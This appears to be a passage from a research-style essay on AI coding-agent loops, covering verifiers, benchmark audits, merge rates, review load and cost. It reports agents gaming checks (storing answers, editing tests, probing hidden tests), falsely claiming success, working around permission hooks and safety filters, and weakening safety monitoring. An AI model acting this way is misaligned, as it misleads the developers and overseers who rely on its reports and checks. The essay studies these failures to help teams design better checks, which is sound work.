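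Repairing a mistake seems to stop it from spreading. When the conversation continued, the next request failed 3–12% of the time after a repaired mistake and 23–31% of the time after an unrepaired one. Part of that gap may be because easier mistakes are more likely to be repaired. Restarting the agent on the broken code without telling it that anything was wrong brought no improvement.

Real verifiers also reject some correct work. Cuadron and Gupta simulated this on 100 chains by sending the failure message after some correct submissions. In the continuing conversation, rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered the completion rate by at most 2 percentage points, but rejecting half of them removed most of the verifier's benefit. GPT-6 Astra completed 49% of these chains without a verifier, 64% with a perfect one and 53% with one that rejected half of its correct submissions. In the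 fresh-conversation setup, Opus 5.5 lost its whole gain at that rejection rate.

The strict reviewers in BOBA-Bench rejected correct work about that often. They also accepted 40–55% of the wrong implementations, whereas the simulated verifier caught every real failure. Using one of these reviewers in place of the perfect verifier would therefore probably bring little or no gain, although nobody ran that experiment.

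## When passing the check is not doing the task

In BOBA-Bench, the agent never saw the tests used to grade it. In most real loops, the agent can read the check and perhaps edit it, and it keeps working until the check passes. Premise 4 assumes that even then, a pass means the person got what they wanted.

### A speed target and a stored answer

Suppose a shop's program takes nine seconds to add up a month of orders, and a developer wants it to take less than one. The loop's check runs the program on a sample file, compares the total with the known answer, 48,210, and measures the time. Three things can go wrong here, and people often confuse them.

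The check may omit a requirement. If the sample file contains no refunds, an agent can rewrite the calculation, accidentally leave out refunds, and still pass by producing the right total in 0.6 seconds.

The check may also reject correct work. If the developer mistyped the total as 48,120, every correct program fails.

Finally, the agent may satisfy the check in a way the check's author didn't intend. It could make the program store the sample file's total and return it whenever that file comes up. The program would then pass almost instantly but be no faster on any other file. Researchers call this reward hacking, specification gaming or cheating, though these terms don't necessarily imply an intent to deceive. It can be unclear whether a solution counts as cheating, because storing answers is normal when people request the same report repeatedly.

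Each fault needs a different fix. A sample file with refunds would expose the omission. Running the slow but correct old program would reveal the mistyped total. Using a new file for each check would make the stored answer fail.

In the acceptance formula, the mistyped total lowers *a*, the chance that right work passes. Missing refunds and stored answers both raise *b*, the chance that wrong work passes. But the effect of stored answers depends on how often the agent uses them, so you can't measure it by testing the verifier on ordinary mistakes.

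### Why a loop makes it worse

A loop tries many times and keeps whatever passes the check. If the odds are the same on every attempt, retrying doesn't change the share of accepted work that is right. Suppose an honest repair succeeds on 10% of attempts and the agent takes a shortcut that passes the check on 2%. About 83% of the accepted work is then right. But an agent may turn to shortcuts more often after honest attempts have failed. If the shortcut rate starts at 2% and rises by two percentage points after each failure, only 56% of the work accepted within ten attempts is right.

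Leaving a requirement out of the check is riskier in a loop because each revision can break anything the check doesn't cover. If the ninth version happens to drop the refund code but runs fast enough to pass, the loop stops and keeps that version.

A check that is too strict mainly causes extra attempts, as long as some correct work can pass. If it rejects all correct work, as with the mistyped total, the agent can pass only by taking a shortcut. The loop then continues until the budget runs out or the agent finds a way to produce the wrong number.

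### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

Such faults are common even in tests that experts have reviewed. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create, and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138.

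In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details. One test imports the function get_annotation, which isn't named in the problem description, so a working repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour missing from the description. One description covers a single fault, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

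The faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

Some models did pass such problems, apparently because they remembered the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from the project's release notes. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. A remembered answer is like the stored answer in the shop's program, except that the model picked it up in training.

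The audit began with problems that a model often failed, so it was better suited to finding tests that reject correct work than tests that accept wrong work. OpenAI next audited SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement, and then withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, some because incomplete repairs can pass. Human reviewers chose tests that pass incomplete repairs as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, while a review led by agents did so in 4.1%.

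Both benchmarks took their tests from real pull requests, whose authors wrote them to check one particular change. Many loops rely on the same kind of tests, usually without having several engineers audit them.

### Tasks that no honest attempt can pass

It can be hard to tell a shortcut from a clever solution. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by making honest success impossible:

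1. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems.
2. A model altered the tests to contradict the task description. It either changed one expected value or added a test that demanded a different result for the same case.
3. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers ran the altered tests on the original repair and on the unrepaired code, and removed any task that either one passed.
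4. Agents attempted the tasks with up to ten submissions and feedback on failures. They could edit the tests, but their instructions forbade it and told them to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description.

Any pass is therefore a shortcut. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the short problems with one changed value. When Claude models and Qwen3-Coder passed the contradictory SWE-bench tests, it was mostly by editing them. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including writing special code for the tested cases.

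These rates don't show how often agents cheat when an honest solution exists, but OpenAI's audits suggest that real tests also conflict with their task descriptions fairly often. The experiment also gives some support to the concern about loops. Across models, allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the average shortcut rate on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

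METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has found models taking shortcuts on tasks that do have honest solutions. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of software tasks, but in every run of one task from another set. In the second set, the model could see the complete scoring code, which may have made shortcuts easier to find. Those tasks may also have been harder.

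A year later, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR (2026) had tested in the same kind of harness. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers neither figure reliable, but a team that counted only the passes in its own loop could overestimate its agent in the same way.

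Agents can also follow the wording of an instruction in a way that defeats its purpose. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

### When the agent reports success

People often rely on an agent's own report of success, and so, in part, does Claude Code's /goal evaluator.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured how often failed agents claim to have succeeded. The main data come from 9,876 runs of τ²-bench, in which eight models handled simulated customer requests. Software compared the final state of each run with the correct one. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 36% (about 6% of all runs) ended with a false claim, such as that the agent had issued a refund when none appeared in the database. In another 44% of the failures, the agent admitted that it couldn't finish,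 handed the customer to a person, or asked whether to proceed.

The share of failures that included a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was 45% for airline requests and 47% for retail requests, but only 3% for telecom requests, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that an outside check discourages false claims, but telecom was the only one of the three areas with such a check, and it produced just 15 false claims.

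On a second benchmark, AppWorld, 75.8% of failures with an explicit status were marked as successes. The models were older, including GPT-4o, and Advani left out runs that ended without a status, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents.

Five models, most of them older, then judged transcripts from τ²-bench and were poor at separating false successes from real ones. The best score was 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and giving the models the full task specification did not improve it. They tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success.

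A simple program trained on word patterns did better, with a score of about 0.83. When each method flagged a tenth of the runs, the program caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But half of the program's flags were false alarms, and its score fell below 0.7 when it was moved between airline and retail requests. Advani recommends using the program to choose which runs a person should inspect, and checking the final state directly where mistakes have serious consequences.

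Coding agents also report success too readily. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents reported 52% of their failed steps as complete without mentioning any shortcoming, compared with 73% of their passed steps. If half of all steps were correct, accepting only those reported this way would raise the correct share to just 58%. Lack of time rarely explained the failures, since only 12% of the failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit.

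An agent's report can be false even when its checks passed. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done". But it had uploaded them to a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in a contributor's fork, so the pull request never received the changes. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to verify a finished feature again. The agent confirmed that all ten parts were complete, but the developer's next message reported an error because the database lacked a column that the feature needed.

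Admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with logs of what they had done. Nine reports contradicted the logs, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion contradicted the logs. The sample is small, but it supports letting a loop act on an agent's admission of failure while still checking claims of success.

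### Hidden and protected tests

In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests from the agents reduced successful shortcuts to almost zero. It also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks, probably because the agents lost information about what the code should do. A loop can use visible tests during the work and hidden ones for the final decision.

Hidden tests may not stay hidden if the loop runs them after every attempt, because each result reveals something about them. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had used intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden test suite. The final tests should therefore give the agent no feedback it can use in another attempt. Hiding a test also doesn't fix a missing requirement, and it makes an unfair rejection harder for the agent to understand.

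Agents may also find an existing solution without seeing the tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a report by Cursor, the code editor company, on Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at SWE-bench Pro. A model used to audit the runs classified 63% of the successful ones as having retrieved a known solution. Looking up an existing fix may be acceptable in ordinary work, but it inflates a score meant to measure problem-solving.

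Making the tests read-only hurts performance less than hiding them. When Zhong and colleagues let agents read the tests but not change them, performance on ordinary tasks recovered, and agents could no longer pass by editing the tests. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly relied on such edits. But the shop's program could still pass with its stored answer, because that shortcut doesn't involve changing the check.

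The protection also depends on the harness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around broken permission hooks or safety filters in fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored. It is safer to run the final check in a separate environment, with a copy of the tests that the agent could never access.

### Several unlike checks

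A shortcut that satisfies one check may fail another. For the shop's program, a loop could compare the old and new versions on random orders, time the new one on a different file, and have a second model read the change.

There is less evidence for combining checks than for hiding tests. In one small comparison, METR searched for cheating by inspecting unusually high scores and by having a model read the transcripts. Of the five cases it found, both methods caught two, inspecting scores alone caught one, and the model alone caught two.

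Models that read transcripts to find shortcuts miss more of them when the work is complicated. Those tested by Zhong and colleagues caught 86–89% of the shortcuts on short problems and 42–65% of those on SWE-bench tasks. Asking the agent whether it cheated is a weak extra check. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that models did not reliably acknowledge their attempts to cheat and described them as wrong less than half the time. No combination of checks helps with a requirement that nobody thought to include.

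### Letting the agent give up

In the main ImpossibleBench runs, agents had instructions to stop if a test was wrong, but the harness kept prompting them for another submission. Zhong and colleagues then added a phrase that an agent could submit to end the run and flag the task for a person. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with only a small loss on ordinary tasks. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

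In an outer loop, this option corresponds to the "blocked" ending. The option doesn't help if the agent doesn't notice the conflict, and an agent that gives up too easily leaves a person with more work.

Instructions alone have mixed results. On the short problems with contradictory tests, the strictest prompt reduced cheating to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3, compared with more than 85% for both with looser prompts. On the SWE-bench tasks, it lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. In a separate METR experiment with 20 runs per prompt, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs, and adding "Please do not cheat" did not change that figure. Yet o3 seemed able to recognize that at least one plan to cheat went against the user's intention. When METR asked ten times whether the plan followed that intention, o3 answered "no" every time.

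The strict ImpossibleBench prompt included instructions for what the agent should do instead of cheating, which may explain why it worked better than a plain ban. But the tasks also differed, so this comparison can't show whether the instructions were the reason.

### Do newer models game checks less?

The best evidence that they do comes from Anthropic's models. *Reward Hacking* summarises tests on impossible tasks from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) quotes figures on dishonest summaries of coding work from a later card. The table shows how often each model cheated or wrote a dishonest summary.

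| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| The same, with an instruction not to cheat | Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Mythos Preview: 20.0% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | Opus 4.6: 24.0% | Mythos Preview: 13.3% |
| The same, with an instruction not to cheat | Opus 4.6: 31.6% | Mythos Preview: 3.8% |
| Dishonest summaries of coding work | Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% | Fable 5: 4.6% |

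According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 is also less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. These results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, but the improvement appears in several measures.

It doesn't hold for every developer, as METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show. Rogero finds that the evidence conflicts on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same general trend, except among Claude models, while SpecBench, another benchmark, found that more capable models cheated less. AISI found attempts to cheat in every model it tested but no clear trend with capability, and thinks the details of training matter more. Rogero also says that models that behave well on standard tasks may start to cheat on harder versions.

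A low measured rate of cheating can also mean that cheating has become harder to detect. METR warned in 2025 that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating could teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. No direct evidence shows that this explains the improvement in Anthropic's models. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was unusually good at completing hidden side tasks undetected, and considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

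Published rates are therefore a poor substitute for testing the loop. A team can change one expected value in a copy of its tests so that no correct program can pass, then run the loop and see whether it ends as blocked or successful.

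## Whether people accept the work

An agent can pass every test without taking a shortcut and still produce a change that a project's maintainers don't want. Acceptance means that the person responsible decides to take the work. When a loop opens pull requests, this decision is the last check before the code becomes part of the product. Premise 1, that the agent produces acceptable work often enough, depends on that decision.

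### Passing, merging and lasting

Suppose an agent has repaired auth.ts and opened a pull request. The tests pass if login works in the cases they cover. A maintainer deciding whether to accept the repair also considers things tests rarely check, such as whether it duplicates an existing function or will be hard to change later.

GitHub records when a change is merged, but a merge doesn't always mean that a person judged the work acceptable, since a bot can merge a change that nobody has read. A maintainer can also want a change and still close the pull request, which counts as a rejection in a dataset. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) quotes a maintainer who closed an agent's pull request because another pull request already combined all the related changes.

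Merged code may not last either, because someone may revert or rewrite it months later. There is little evidence on how often this happens. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study of agent-introduced faults that static analysis can detect, which found that 22.7% of them remained in the projects' latest versions. That figure covers only faults, and the share of sound agent code that survives could be quite different.

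### Maintainers review code that passed the tests

METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 agent-written patches for issues in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all but 31 passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one, and gave a main reason for each rejection.

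The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted 68% of them. On average, they rated these patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many of the rejections concerned small points on which reviewers differ.

METR uses the 68% as a baseline and divides each model's acceptance rate by it, so if maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent patches that had passed the tests. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the models' adjusted test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

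Some maintainers rejected patches because the code was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Others found that patches passed the tests but broke other code or didn't resolve the issue. The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. From Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, mainly code quality improved. GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of the Claude models.

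METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. But each agent had only one attempt, while a human contributor usually revises a patch after review, and the human patches in the baseline had already been through that process. An agent that could respond to review would probably do better, so the result does not show the limit of what these models can do. The maintainers also had no continuous integration results to consult, and all the models are now more than a year old.

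Most of the changes were small, with human patches averaging about 17 changed lines. In an earlier study, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks whose human solutions averaged more than 500 lines. Larger changes give a reviewer more to object to, so people may well accept a smaller share of the work on the long tasks that developers now give to loops.

### FrontierCode grades for mergeability

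Maintainers are too slow and too expensive to review every new model's work. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tried to write their standards down instead. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe the first version of the benchmark, from June 2026. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, and spent more than 40 hours on each task. Every criterion is either a blocker, which would stop a maintainer from merging the change, or a non-blocker, such as readability. The grading works as follows:

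1. The software runs the maintainers' tests on the agent's code. If a valid solution uses different function names, a model adapts the tests to it.
2. It runs the project's build and style checks.
3. It runs the agent's own tests on the original, unrepaired code, where they have to fail.
4. It checks that the change stays within limits on which files it touches and how many lines it adds.
5. A model grades qualities such as design against written instructions.
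6. If the work fails any blocker, it scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets.

In one task, the agent had to add a function, LOG_WARNING, and use it for every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used it for only the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error stream. The output is identical, so an ordinary test would pass. But if someone later makes LOG_WARNING write to a file, the warning will be split between two places. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution scored zero.

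Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, published on 27 October 2026, uses more projects, larger changes and 43% more blockers than the previous version. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a good programmer would infer without being told. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code, the agent should also fix the same bug in a similar part. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 43.9% to 19.3%, which widened the gap between the two models from about 11 points to 26.

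Two weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). This doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of its changes. Work that clears every blocker can still lose points on other criteria, so the share of attempts that clear them is at least as high as the score. For instance, if such work earned 80% of the available points on average, a score of 49.1% would mean that about 61% of attempts cleared the blockers.

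A fixed list of criteria removes the variation between reviewers that METR measured, but it makes one maintainer's preferences the standard. Another maintainer might have accepted the LOG_WARNING solution with a comment. The benchmark still measures acceptance more closely than a test score does. Even the strongest models lose about half the points.

### Merge rates in public projects

Field data can show what happens to agents' work on tasks that weren't designed for a study. The main source is AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. Its first large release has more than 930,000 pull requests, but researchers mostly use the 33,596 from projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). Those date from December 2024 to July 2025. The table shows the share merged, as Ehsani and colleagues reported it.

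| Tool | Pull requests | All tasks | Documentation | Bug fixes | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 92% | 82% | 68% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 75% | 57% | 2 of 3 |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 71% | 43% | 35% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 61% | 42% | 27% |
| All tools | 33,596 | 71% | 84% | 64% | 55% |

With nearly every tool, people accept documentation changes most often, and they usually accept performance changes least often. Changes that touch more lines or files are also less likely to be accepted, and each additional failed check in continuous integration is associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge.

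The totals depend on the mix of tools. Across all tools, documentation is 20 points ahead of bug fixes, but the gap is 10 points for Codex and 6 for Cursor. Codex opened 65% of the pull requests in this release and about half of the 71,677 in a later one that runs to October 2025. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) warns that patterns in the combined data can therefore contradict the patterns within each tool.

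The ranking of the tools isn't stable either. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), Claude's pull requests were the most likely to be merged. Its lead was significant over Cursor, Devin and Copilot, but not over Codex.

Overall, maintainers accept people's pull requests more often than agents'. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a comparison in which maintainers merged Claude Code's pull requests less often than ones that the developers using it wrote themselves for the same projects. This comparison is fairer than most, although developers may give the agent different work from what they do themselves.

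### Why a merge rate isn't an acceptance rate

Developers choose which tasks to give an agent, and they can discard a poor result before it becomes a pull request. A tool whose users mostly ask for small documentation changes, or review the code before submitting it, will have a high merge rate even if its model is ordinary.

The person who started the agent may also be the one who merges the change. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that project owners or members had started at least 44% of the agent pull requests in a sample of 317 projects, compared with 28% of the human ones. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from the account of the developer who runs them, so for a maintainer working alone, the pull request can be a formality before they merge their own work.

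The timing fits this explanation. Of the agent pull requests merged in the popular projects, 57.7% were merged within six minutes of being opened. Those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. In projects with both kinds of contributor, 9.6% of agent pull requests and 2.9% of human ones were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment. A fast merge doesn't show that a second person accepted the work, though some of these developers may have read the code carefully before opening the pull request.

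Much also depends on the project. Russo estimates that differences between projects explain about two-fifths of the variation in how long agent pull requests wait, even after accounting for the tool, the task and the size of the change. Rejection rates also vary more from project to project for agents' work than for people's.

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same dependence in 1,262 agent pull requests meant to make software faster. Maintainers merged 33% of them in projects that had merged few of their other agent pull requests, and 84% in projects that had merged most of the others. What the change did, how the agent described it and whether it came with tests made no detectable difference.

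A closed pull request is equally hard to interpret. Ehsani and colleagues read 600 rejected ones and sorted them by main reason:

| Reason | Share of the 600 |
|---|---|
| No meaningful human response before it closed | 38% |
| Duplicate of other work | 23% |
| Failed build or tests | 17% |
| Unwanted feature | 4% |
| Incorrect code | 3% |
| Incomplete code | 2% |

Most of the rest had other reasons, such as targeting the wrong branch, or were no longer accessible. A few were never meant to be merged, including some with "DO NOT MERGE" in the title. Another study, cited in *Who Finishes the Job?*, found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7% of rejections. Merge rates can therefore overstate or understate how often agents do good work, because they count changes merged unread as successes and duplicates of good work as failures.

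### Merged changes that don't deliver

Qi and colleagues also tested whether the merged fixes worked by rerunning 30 that had included a change to the tests. Eighteen achieved the claimed speedup, three improved speed by less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or slowed the program. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover.

The review of one pull request in the study looked careful, but the reviewers seem to have relied on the agent's own description of a speedup. Devin reported that it had cut the time to calculate free slots in a calendar app from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. Three minutes later, a maintainer suggested a stricter time limit for the new performance test. A second maintainer approved the change, and the first merged it about an hour after Devin had opened it. Nobody reported measuring the speed again,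 though the claim may well be true.

Maintainers weren't simply rejecting good work either, since the claimed gain held up in only six of the 23 rejected fixes that the researchers could rerun. But comparing this result with the 18 of 30 can't show whether maintainers can tell good fixes from bad, because the researchers chose the two groups differently and used a rougher test for the rejected fixes.

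For a team that runs its own loop, the merge rate is a poor estimate of *p*, the share of attempts that are right. A better record would show how many changes were read by someone other than the person running the loop, how much that reader altered them, and whether the code is still there some months later. The alterations can be large. Qi and colleagues cite a study in which projects merged most of Claude Code's pull requests, but a person had to revise the code in nearly half of the merged ones first.

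### Who reviews an agent's changes

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, looked for evidence of human review in the same 33,596 pull requests. They found no recorded review for 61% of them and reviews only by AI agents for another 23%. People took part in reviewing the remaining 16%. These figures alone don't establish that maintainers accept agents' work without checking it.

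The comparison with human work weakens that conclusion. In projects with both agent and human pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent ones and 30.8% of the human ones, so programmers' own changes also often go in without a recorded review. The 16% figure is lower mainly because it includes many projects outside this comparison, where review of any kind was rarer. A maintainer can also read a change and merge it without commenting, which the data would record as no review.

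People's role in the review differs more. Among reviewed pull requests in these projects, people did the whole review for 25% of the human ones and 8% of the agent ones. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human work. Duma and colleagues put nearly all other remarks in one category, from detailed criticism to a bare "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so even a recorded human review may be cursory.

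When one agent reviews another's pull request, the check may be unreliable, since the reviewing models in BOBA-Bench did little better than guessing. A person who only passes the reviewing agent's complaints back to the first agent adds little independent judgement.

### More changes than people can read

Outer loops can add pull requests without adding reviewers. A reviewer who has two hours a day and needs 20 minutes for each change can review six a day. If a nightly loop opens 30, the reviewer can either leave 24 waiting or spend four minutes on each. Four minutes is enough to see that the tests passed and that the description sounds reasonable, but not much else, so the approval adds little to the automated check.

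Published company figures suggest that this could happen quickly. Stripe reports about 1,300 agent-written pull requests a week, or 260 per working day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 43 hours a day. Stripe's count, like Mozilla's 423 security fixes in a month, is self-reported and doesn't measure how many changes reviewers rejected or rewrote.

Google DeepMind's figure is more informative about how much people contribute. In October 2026 the company reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. This figure is also self-reported and depends on what the company counts as steering, but it suggests that most changes there don't yet come from a loop that runs without human help.

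Lulla and colleagues quote developers who say that nightly loops open more pull requests than a team can review, and that tired reviewers become a "rubber stamp". Osmani had up to 80 or 90 pull requests a day to review in one popular project, from all kinds of contributors. At five minutes each, they would fill a working day. He also nearly published changes prepared by his own agents when he had read their research but not their code. When he looked closely, he found that the changes would have made the product more complicated for little benefit.

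Broader data fit this picture but don't prove it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence linking AI contributions to greater pressure on reviewers in open-source projects and to defensive measures such as disclosure rules. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding that automated review has overtaken human review in projects that adopt coding agents. The fast merges that Russo counted and the many pull requests that closed without a human response are also what one would expect if maintainers were overloaded.

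Other results don't fit this explanation as well. If the volume of agent changes had made people careless about those changes in particular, human participation would be lower for them than for human work in the same project, and it isn't. People who do review AI-generated code also seem to put more effort into it, which adds to their work but doesn't look like automatic approval. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code took 11.8% more rounds than human-written code.

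None of these studies measures reviewers' attention directly. Researchers could do so by planting known errors in pull requests and comparing how many the same reviewers catch when the queue is short and when it is long. It is plausible, but not yet proven, that reviewers facing many pull requests approve them without really checking.

A team can limit how many pull requests a loop has open at once without waiting for that experiment. It can also close some pull requests before anyone reads them. Osmani's project doesn't accept translations, because its maintainers can't check them, so a scheduled agent can close those pull requests under a written rule. This shortens the queue without relying on a model to judge code quality.

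## What loops and checks cost

A cap on open pull requests protects the reviewers' time, but every change they read still costs money, as does every attempt that never reaches them. Premise 5 holds for a task if the total is less than the cost of the alternative, such as a person doing the work by hand.

### The cost of one accepted change

Let *G* be the cost of making one attempt, including the tokens used by any helper agents, and *V* the cost of checking it by machine. A share *s* of attempts passes the check. A person then reviews every attempt that passed, at a cost of *R* each, and accepts a share *r* of them.

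If the attempts are alike and independent, the loop needs 1/*s* of them on average to get one past the machine check, so each change that reaches the reviewer has already cost (*G* + *V*)/*s*. The review adds *R*. On average the reviewer has to read 1/*r* changes to find one worth accepting. The cost per accepted change is therefore

((*G* + *V*)/*s* + *R*)/*r*.

Suppose an attempt costs $4 to make and $1 to check, and half of the attempts pass. Each passing attempt then costs $10. A reviewer who costs $90 an hour spends 20 minutes on each passing attempt, which adds $30, and accepts half of them. Each accepted change therefore costs ($10 + $30)/0.5 = $80.

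| Situation | Cost per accepted change |
|---|---|
| As described | $80 |
| Making an attempt costs half as much | $72 |
| Making and machine checking are both free | $60 |
| The reviewer accepts 80% instead of 50% | $50 |

Making the change by hand costs $75 if a programmer at the same rate takes half an hour and the change is reviewed once. The loop is slightly more expensive when it costs $80 and much cheaper when it costs $50.

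The $50 figure applies if the acceptance rate rises because the agent produces more good work. If it rises because a stricter check stops more bad work before a person sees it, fewer attempts pass. A quarter of all attempts in the example are acceptable, so for the reviewer to accept 80% of what arrives, only 31% of attempts can pass the check, and the cost comes to $57.50. That is still a large saving, and the stricter check could cost up to about $6.60 per attempt, instead of $1, before the saving disappeared.

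Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article that recommends a similar measure: the total cost of AI-assisted development divided by the number of merged pull requests, with defects and rework tracked alongside. The tracking is essential because a reviewer who approves everything unread brings *R* to zero and *r* to one, which lowers the cost in the example to $10 without counting the damage from bad changes. The formula also leaves out the work of building the loop and the time that changes spend waiting. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the company's median wait for a first review was often several hours.

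### What one attempt costs

An attempt can cost much less than $4. When Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5.5 on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, each attempt cost about $0.40 at list prices, and the model solved at least 36 of the tasks in every run. At that price, human review would account for nearly all of the total cost.

For Opus 5.5, the dearest of the three harnesses cost 8% more than the cheapest. For GLM-5.3-Flash it cost three to four times as much. Liu and Han trace such gaps to three causes:

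- The harness sends a system prompt and tool descriptions with every step. These take up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent.
- Harnesses keep different amounts of history. Claude Code, for example, also keeps the model's own reasoning.
- The same model takes more steps in some harnesses than in others.

The main cause of the difference in token use between harnesses depends on the model. GLM-5.3-Flash took about as many steps in Claude Code as in mini-SWE-agent, so the difference between those two came from the amount of text per step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. Its history grew with every step, so mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite having the shortest system prompt.

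With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost more than OpenCode, but its success rate was not detectably higher. Claude Code solved 41 of 90 attempts at 4.28 yuan per solved task, and OpenCode solved 36 at 1.36 yuan.

The project's code affects the bill too. Convective's *5 Ways Sloppy Code Inflates Your AI Bill* describes an experiment at Thoughtworks where an engineer split a file of 17,155 lines into smaller ones. The same follow-up change then used 27,360 input tokens instead of 159,564. The original file was very large, so most projects can expect a smaller saving.

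### Does more checking pay for itself?

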